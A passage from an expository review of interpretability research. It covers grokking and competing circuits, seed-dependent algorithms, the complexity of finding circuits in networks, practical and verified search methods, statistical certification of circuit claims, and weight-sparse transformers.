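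The threshold also depended on the network's starting weights. A network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that already contained the general circuit kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of a single critical dataset size oversimplified. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing what the network has already learned. In the shuffle-tracking experiments, for example, training first on parity changed which algorithm a model used.

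### How much does weight norm explain?

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks can grok without weight decay, which their theory does not explain. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favor efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) presents such networks as a refutation of the theory. In its experiments, networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm rose. This shows that the norm doesn't have to fall, but it is weaker evidence against the role of efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it needs less norm per unit of output, and the total norm may rise just because the logits are growing.

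*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows more directly that the more efficient solution is not always the more general one. In one of its problems, the solution with the smallest weight norm only memorises the data, so ordinary weight decay alone does not lead to generalisation.

Weight decay may also work in other ways. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that it mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) emphasises the size of each update relative to the weights, which increases when weight decay shrinks the weights or the learning rate rises. Both explanations concern how learning resumes after memorisation, so they are compatible with the idea that efficiency determines which circuit the network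 ends up with.

A network may also lose its general circuit. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay learned to generalise and later lost the ability, while the same network with a small amount of weight decay stayed accurate.

Researchers have also tried to predict when a network will generalise, or how large it must be to do so:

- *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked. The time required was proportional to weight decay to the power of −0.64, so doubling the weight decay would cut it by about 36 per cent. The share of the data used for training had a steeper effect.
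- *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five models of the same width generalised at similar weight norms, with a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of the average.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise in models of different widths. It used the width at which the two times cross to predict how large a model must be to grok. When weight decay varied, only 19 of 42 combinations of settings provided usable data. In these, knowing the crossing point did not significantly improve a prediction based on the modulus and the weight decay.

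Five models of the same width are too few to establish a universal threshold, and even if models generalise at the same weight norm, the norm may not be the cause. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls the earlier evidence for a threshold purely observational, but argues that the norm does control the delay before generalisation.

Predicting the algorithm may be easier than predicting how the network implements it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varied the learning rule on modular addition. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm based on waves, but the circuit included anywhere from 60 to 99 per cent of the layer's neurons. The circuits with more neurons were more robust to deletions, while the more concentrated ones adapted about twice as fast to a related task.

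### Data diversity and in-context learning

In Varma and colleagues' theory, both circuits fit the training data equally well. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines a task in which memorising eventually fits the training data better. Each training sequence comes from one of *K* ten-state Markov chains, each with its own probabilities of moving between states. A two-layer transformer has to predict the next state without being told which chain produced the sequence.

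The network can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Or it can recognise which of the *K* chains it is seeing and recall that chain's probabilities, which requires a shorter sequence but works only for chains in the training data. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four strategies:

| Strategy | Circuit |
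|---|---|
| General, single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP block turns the frequencies into a prediction |
| General, pairs | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next |
| Memorised, single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the MLP blocks use the result and the current state to recall a chain's probabilities |
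| Memorised, pairs | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP block uses the average and the current state to recall a chain's probabilities |

Gibson and colleagues traced these circuits by replacing the value on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the prediction changed. They also tested the last circuit with an interchange intervention. When they moved the averaged code from a sequence produced by chain B into a sequence produced by chain A, the network predicted the next state using B's probabilities.

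All the networks began with the general strategy for single states, and what they did next depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, a network memorised them. With more, it suddenly formed an induction head, and if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains, it later replaced the induction head with the memorising circuit for pairs. The circuit an analyst finds in a network trained on 1,000 chains therefore depends on when training stopped.

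Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race. Suppose the network blends the predictions of two circuits:

prediction = θ × (prediction of circuit *a*) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of circuit *b*)

Training raises θ when circuit *a* gives the right answer a higher probability than circuit *b* does. It also multiplies the gradient for *a*'s weights by θ and the gradient for *b*'s weights by 1 − θ. At θ = 0.9, the factor for *a* is nine times the factor for *b*. A small early lead can therefore become permanent, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end. Memorising more chains takes longer, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are, so training produces the induction head once there are enough chains.

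Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorising faster, raised the threshold tenfold. The first intervention is particularly convincing because it changed the speed of learning without changing what the network could compute.

The upper threshold seems to reflect capacity, since the network has to store every chain's probabilities in its weights. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from the time before the network switched to memorising, which grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − *K*)². At that rate, the switch would take about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. A second method gave a limit near 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP block reduced the limit tenfold.

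The simplified model had no induction head, but it also learned the general strategy for pairs when there were enough chains and the averaged code had about 100 dimensions, one for each transition probability. A transformer can therefore carry out this strategy with two different mechanisms. Their circuits differ in size because the averaging mechanism needs a much wider internal code.

### Two ways to sort a list

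Gatmiry and colleagues found two algorithms in networks that differed only in their initial weights. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer and no position codes, to sort lists of 16 different numbers. One layer is enough for this task. When they removed the second attention layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell almost to zero. Removing the first attention layer stopped all of them from sorting.

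In the single-stage networks, which don't need the second attention layer, the first attention layer attends to the next number in order and to a few larger ones. The remaining layers apparently select from these candidates. In the two-stage networks, the first layer largely handles neighbouring numbers that are close together, while the second handles wider gaps. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a different number, the second usually selected a number between the current one and that one.

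This division of labour matters for longer lists. If a list contains *K* different numbers from 1 to *N*, the average gap is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With *N* = 128, the gap is about 7.6 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 64. Single-stage networks fail on runs of consecutive numbers, which are rare in short lists but common in long ones. Two-stage networks sort these runs correctly and still work on lists much longer than those used in training.

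The relative size of the two layers' initial weights was enough to determine the outcome. The first three rows of the table cover 100 seeds each.

| Setting | Share of two-stage networks |
|---|---|
| Both layers start at a scale of 0.01 | 26% |
| Second layer starts at 0.013 | 100% |
| First layer starts at 0.012 | 0% |
| Numbers up to 64 | Almost none |
| Numbers up to 512 | Most |
| Embedding width of 32 | 100% |
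| Embedding width of 80 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If that layer can solve the task on its own, the other need not develop. One layer is less likely to be enough when the task is harder or the network is narrower.

Using both layers does not always help with longer inputs. When the task was to find the smallest number, the single-stage networks did better on long lists. A network with two heads per layer could also sort long lists without its second attention layer. Knowing only how many layers a circuit uses is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave on new inputs.

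### Outcomes that split across seeds

Other tasks show similar splits. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers that had learned to add or count could handle longer sequences than those in training. For both tasks, accuracy across seeds fell into two clusters. For addition, the split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the lowest probability the network gave to any token in the answer, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain it.

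Gibson and colleagues saw the same pattern at the lower threshold. With 94 chains, some of the 64 seeds formed an induction head early and others never did. Away from the threshold, the number of chains largely determined the outcome. So randomness matters most when the competing circuits are closely matched.

Averaging over seeds can hide such a split, because a mean accuracy of 50 per cent may mean that half of the networks work perfectly and the other half do not work at all. A small number of runs can also miss one of the circuits. If 26 per cent of networks are two-stage, as in the sorting experiment, there is a 22 per cent chance that five runs will produce none, and a 5 per cent chance that ten runs will.

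### Does gradient descent prefer general circuits?

In an online debate about grokking that began before most of these experiments, one side argued that gradient descent favours general circuits as such, because more training examples reinforce them. If a network memorises two examples with a separate attention head for each, each example strengthens only its own head and may damage the other. If a single head handles both examples, both strengthen it. On this view, shallow circuits, which each cover a few examples, gradually merge into more general ones.

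The other side suspected that modular arithmetic was a special case with only two solutions, memorising and the true rule. A memorising circuit has many parameters, and only one example supports each answer it stores, so its predictions never reach full confidence. The small remaining error strengthens the general circuit once one exists. Participants tried to settle the disagreement by raising the learning rate after memorisation, but the results varied by task.

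Ungrokking is strong evidence against an unconditional preference for general circuits. The general circuit gets every example in the smaller training set right, so all of them should reinforce it, yet the network loses it. A circuit's efficiency explains this better than the number of examples it covers. However, the runs that paused at partial accuracy suggest there may be several general circuits of increasing efficiency, which somewhat supports the idea of gradual replacement.

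A further objection was that a shallow circuit might be hard to replace even if a general one would be better. The critic compared this to a metal made of many small crystals. A single large crystal would have less energy, but the atoms would first have to pass through arrangements with more. Similarly, a shallow circuit that works contributes to the right answers, so removing it makes the network worse. In reply, a defender of the first view pointed out that a large network can contain both circuits and shift gradually from one to the other:

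output = *a* × (shallow circuit) + (1 − *a*) × (general circuit)

The answers stay correct as *a* falls from 1 to 0. The critic objected that this only describes how a network discards one of two circuits it already has.

In grokking, the network does not seem to have to get worse before it can improve. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. Over the next 1,300 steps, the logits from both circuits grew while the training loss and the weight norm fell. Loss on new inputs began to fall at around step 3,500. The team's measures of the two circuits are imperfect.

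*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) demonstrates this with a model that has two weights. The model computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, but with weights of 2 and 0, for instance, the model computes 2*a* instead of *a* + *b*. While the loss stays close to zero, weight decay moves the model along the line of weights that fit the example to about 1 and 1, which have the smallest norm and add any two numbers correctly.

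But a barrier can exist even if the answers stay correct, because the weight decay penalty may rise as one circuit replaces the other. In Varma and colleagues' formula, a circuit with strength *w* adds a penalty of *w* to the power of 2/κ, multiplied by the square of its norm at full strength. If the two strengths always add up to 1 and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one, then with κ = 1.2 the penalty falls steadily to its minimum as the general circuit takes over. With κ = 3, it first rises by about 0.5 per cent. The barrier is higher when the circuits are almost equally efficient. If the memorising circuit needs only 10 per cent more norm, still with κ = 3, the penalty rises by 16 per cent.

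When Gatmiry and colleagues extended training from 60,000 to 100,000 steps in their experiment on embedding width, none of the 775 sorting networks switched from one algorithm to the other, although 16 stopped solving the task. A barrier could explain this, or networks that already sort almost perfectly may have too little error left to drive a change.

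## Estimating what it costs an analyst to find a circuit

To explain a trained network, an analyst has to find the circuit among all the subsets of its components. When there are only a few components, the analyst can test every subset. Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons had 4,096 subsets each. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Testing each subset on 2,048 pairs of prompts took about 34 million interventions for one model.

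At a thousand tests per second, checking every subset of 14 components takes 16 seconds, and checking every subset of 60 takes about 37 million years. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, far too many to check this way.

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. There are about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways to order 60 numbers, but a computer can sort them almost instantly because it doesn't have to check every ordering. How much work it takes to find a circuit depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

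### Which searches have a shortcut?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this question for multilayer perceptrons, measuring circuit size in neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the analyst removes all the other neurons. Each problem has a local version, in which the circuit only has to work on inputs the analyst specifies, and a global version, in which it has to work on every possible input.

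| What the analyst wants to find | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose values carry the answer from one input to others | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
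| Whether the output survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable | Polynomial | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not to another | Polynomial | Unknown |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a correct one. Such a method for any of these problems would lead to one for all of them and prove that P = NP. In the local version of the circuit problem, the analyst can check a candidate by running it on the given input. The global version is probably harder, because even checking a candidate involves exponentially many inputs.

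Counting a task's circuits is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any, so no efficient method is likely to work for all networks. Finding backups is also hard in general. However, Adolfi and colleagues show that the analyst can check whether the output survives if the given set is small, because testing all its subsets is then feasible.

Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even if the network has few layers and small weights. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't solve the problem, because under standard assumptions no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or within whatever percentage of its size the analyst chooses. Randomised methods that are usually right face similar limits. These results don't rule out a polynomial-time method that always stays within some larger factor, such as twice the smallest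 size.

### A puzzle hidden in a network

Adolfi and colleagues prove these results by turning problems already known to be hard into circuit searches. One of their proofs uses the clique problem, which is to find *k* people in a group who all know one another. The corresponding network has four layers:

1. A single input neuron connects to one neuron for each person.
2. Each person's neuron is active when the input is 1.
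3. The next layer has one neuron for each pair of people who know each other. It is active only if both of their neurons are active.
4. The output neuron is active only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among *k* people.

The analyst then looks for a sufficient circuit with at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons. For *k* = 4, the limit is 12. The circuit must include the input neuron, the output neuron and six pair neurons, which leaves room for the neurons of only four people. Four people can form six pairs only if they all know one another, so an analyst who finds the circuit has also found the clique.

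We can extend this construction to create two circuits of equal size, only one of which is hard to find. We add *k* newcomers who all know one another but nobody else. The analyst can easily find their circuit by following the connections. If the original group also contains a clique, the network has a second circuit with the same number of neurons and the same output for both possible inputs, but finding it is as hard as finding the clique. When *k* grows in proportion to the size of the group, all known methods take exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

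The two circuits in this example use the same algorithm in different places, so one is harder to find only because the surrounding network obscures it. An analyst who stopped after finding the easy circuit would have a correct explanation of the output but would not know about the other one.

If P ≠ NP, the proof rules out a fast method that works for every network. It does not show that ordinary trained networks are hard to analyse, since there is no obvious reason why training would produce the hard cases the proof relies on. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Redundancy could help, because a search is more likely to find a circuit when there are many, but the analyst then has to choose between more competing explanations.

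In cryptography, an indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised procedure that rewrites a circuit without changing its function and meets a worst-case guarantee. For any two circuits with the same size and function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from noticeably better than by guessing, even if the originals are easy to tell apart. This guarantee concerns the rewritten circuits and does not imply that either original is hard to find.

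### Faster searches and what they give up

Practical methods avoid the hard problem by finding a circuit that may not be the smallest. ACDC is a greedy method that tests edges one at a time and immediately removes any that have little effect. One pass through GPT-2 small requires 32,491 tests, each on a batch of prompts. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, in which at least one component is necessary but others may not be.

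Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this from three stronger kinds of minimality. Their toy network has two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR:

*v*₁ = *x*₂

*v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁

*v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂

*v*₆ = 0

The identical components cancel, so the network's output is *x*₂. The table gives an example of each kind of minimal circuit in this network.

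| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*₂ and *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | *v*₁ |

Greedy removal deletes *v*₆ and then stops at five components, because removing any one of them changes the output. It misses two circuits that have no component in common: *v*₁, which reads *x*₂ directly, and the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄, which recovers *x*₂ from the other two signals.

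Circuits with weaker guarantees can take far fewer tests to find. To find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search, the analyst lists the components in some order and tests the first half. If that half works, the breaking point is in it; otherwise it is in the second half. Repeating this takes about 15 tests for the edges of GPT-2 small, whereas finding a locally minimal circuit by repeated greedy passes could take about 528 million.

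Gradient attribution, also known as attribution patching, avoids testing each edge separately. It estimates what would happen if an edge carried its value from another prompt:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − original value) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the value. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, are enough to estimate the effects of all edges. The number of runs therefore doesn't grow with the number of edges, but the estimates can be badly wrong for large changes. For example, a ReLU neuron with an input of −1 has a gradient of zero, so the estimated effect of raising its input to 3 is also zero, although its output would rise by 3.

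A third approach is to learn a mask by gradient descent, as Chen and colleagues did in their search with an overlap penalty. Each step takes roughly one forward and one backward pass, so the total compute depends mainly on the number of steps and the batch size. The search can evaluate edges together, but it may converge to a poor solution. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use learned masks to remove nodes. They report that some superfluous nodes often remain, which they remove by hand.

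Redundancy affects the three methods differently. Suppose two identical routes, *a* and *b*, carry the same signal, which is 0 or 1, and the output is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. When the signal is 1, either route is enough:

- Greedy removal deletes the route it tests first and keeps the other.
- Gradient attribution gives both routes a score of zero, because a small change in either leaves the output at 1. An analyst who keeps only components with high scores will lose both.
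- A learned mask that rewards small circuits will usually keep one route, and the random seed may determine which.

The results can also depend on which pairs of prompts the analyst chooses. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases instead of such pairs. They average the weight gradients over several wordings of each example, then look for directions that the examples share. They rank heads and MLP matrices by how much each contributes to those directions.

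For IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published circuit. This comparison measures agreement with one known circuit, so a method that found a different working circuit would score worse. Zhang and colleagues also measure how much the model's behaviour changes when they corrupt the highest-ranked components. This shows that the components matter, but not that they can do the task alone.

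### Proving that a circuit works

Most methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may still fail on slightly different inputs. Hadad and colleagues address this with a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's outputs. They join the original network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier checks that their outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. Greedy search removes a component only if the remaining circuit passes this check.

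They compared this with ordinary greedy search on four image datasets. Size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the others.

| Dataset | Size, sampled inputs | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled inputs | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
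| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but the search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. The networks were small vision models, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

Hadad and colleagues also prove that greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The XOR network does not meet this condition, since *v*₁ works alone but *v*₁ and *v*₂ together do not. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if a circuit must work for every value the removed components could take over a sufficiently wide range of inputs. Restoring a component then gives it one of the values for which the circuit already works.

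This stricter requirement can change the number of circuits. In the example with two routes, either route works alone if the other is always 0, so an analyst using zero ablation would find two circuits of one component each. Under the stricter test, *b* can also be 1, so the output may be 1 even when the signal is 0, and *a* alone fails. *b* alone fails for the same reason, which leaves one circuit containing both components.

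Proving that no smaller circuit exists requires a different search. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. A blocking set includes at least one component from every working circuit, so if one set contains *a* and *b* and another contains only *c*, every working circuit needs at least two components. They then calculated the smallest number of components needed to include one from every blocking set they had found. In some runs, greedy search had found a circuit of exactly this size, so no smaller one was possible.

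### How many interventions does a claim need?

Even without a verifier, an analyst can establish a claim about a circuit with a known probability of error. He et al. study claims about the size of the smallest circuit that carries the answer. They use interchange interventions, which replace the values of some components with the values those components take on another input. An intervention succeeds if the network then gives the answer for that other input. They count a set of components as sufficient if interventions on it succeed at a rate above a chosen threshold.

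Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, were trained to give the parity of a sequence after each bit. All were 100 per cent accurate. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

They also tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture on IOI. The five differed from each other only in their random seeds. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. At the same threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five needed two. Exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient in each of the five, so the smallest circuit was unique by this test. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

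A difference in circuit size is only weak evidence of a different algorithm. If the best pair succeeds 94.9 per cent of the time in one model and 95.1 per cent in another, a 95 per cent threshold gives the models different circuit sizes even though they behave almost identically. In the language models, He and colleagues also changed the heads only at the last token, so their test could miss differences in how the models processed the earlier names.

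Their main theoretical result is a minimum for the average number of interventions needed to certify a claim:

number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) / *D*\*

Here α is the permitted probability of certifying a false claim, and log is the natural logarithm. *D*\* is the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false, if the analyst divides the interventions in the best possible way.

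For a single set of components with success rate *p* and threshold τ, this becomes

*D*\* = *p* log(*p*/τ) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − τ))

Suppose the analyst wants to show, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, that a set succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

| True success rate | *D*\* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
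| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,230 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | about 21,200 |
| 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

Near the threshold, halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the work needed to establish the claim. In tests on circuits, He and colleagues needed 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

*D*\* can also be zero because the analyst observes too little. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs had exactly the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. An analyst who recorded only those inputs and outputs could not tell the two apart, however many trials they ran. But recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials. Access to internal values is therefore a major advantage over certification from examples, which relies on outputs alone.

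They then tested their method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They used a search to propose small sets of heads, and a pilot experiment to predict how many interventions each claim of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" would need. The final tests certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the claims.

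These estimates do not include the initial search for candidates. Showing that at most *k* heads are enough requires only one set that works, but showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling them out took about 1,000 interventions for the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for the pairs. The models have 56,280 to 165,600 pairs of heads, and about 6 million to 32 million sets of three. The number of interventions needed to rule out every smaller circuit therefore rises steeply with the size of the circuit.

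In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, He and colleagues could establish the exact size of the smallest circuit. The smallest circuit for recalling a country's capital had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. All three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

Testing candidates on a batch of prompts is less reliable, because the best result may be partly due to luck. In the six GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this approach accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. He et al.'s method accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

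### Training networks with smaller circuits

Another way to make the analyst's search easier is to change how the network is built. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At any given loss on the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss on Python code. An edge here is a single non-zero weight, a much finer unit than an edge between whole heads or MLP blocks.

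The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' nodes from the full models severely reduced performance, so no backup in the models could fully replace them.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal. The full model did start closing long nested lists with only one bracket. Correctly predicting this mistake is stronger evidence for their interpretation than accuracy on the original task.

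Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Adding more weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed made circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

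They are therefore also trying to use sparse models to explain ordinary models. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal values into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output a single mark instead of a double one. This suggests the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but the models could still use different circuits to compute it.
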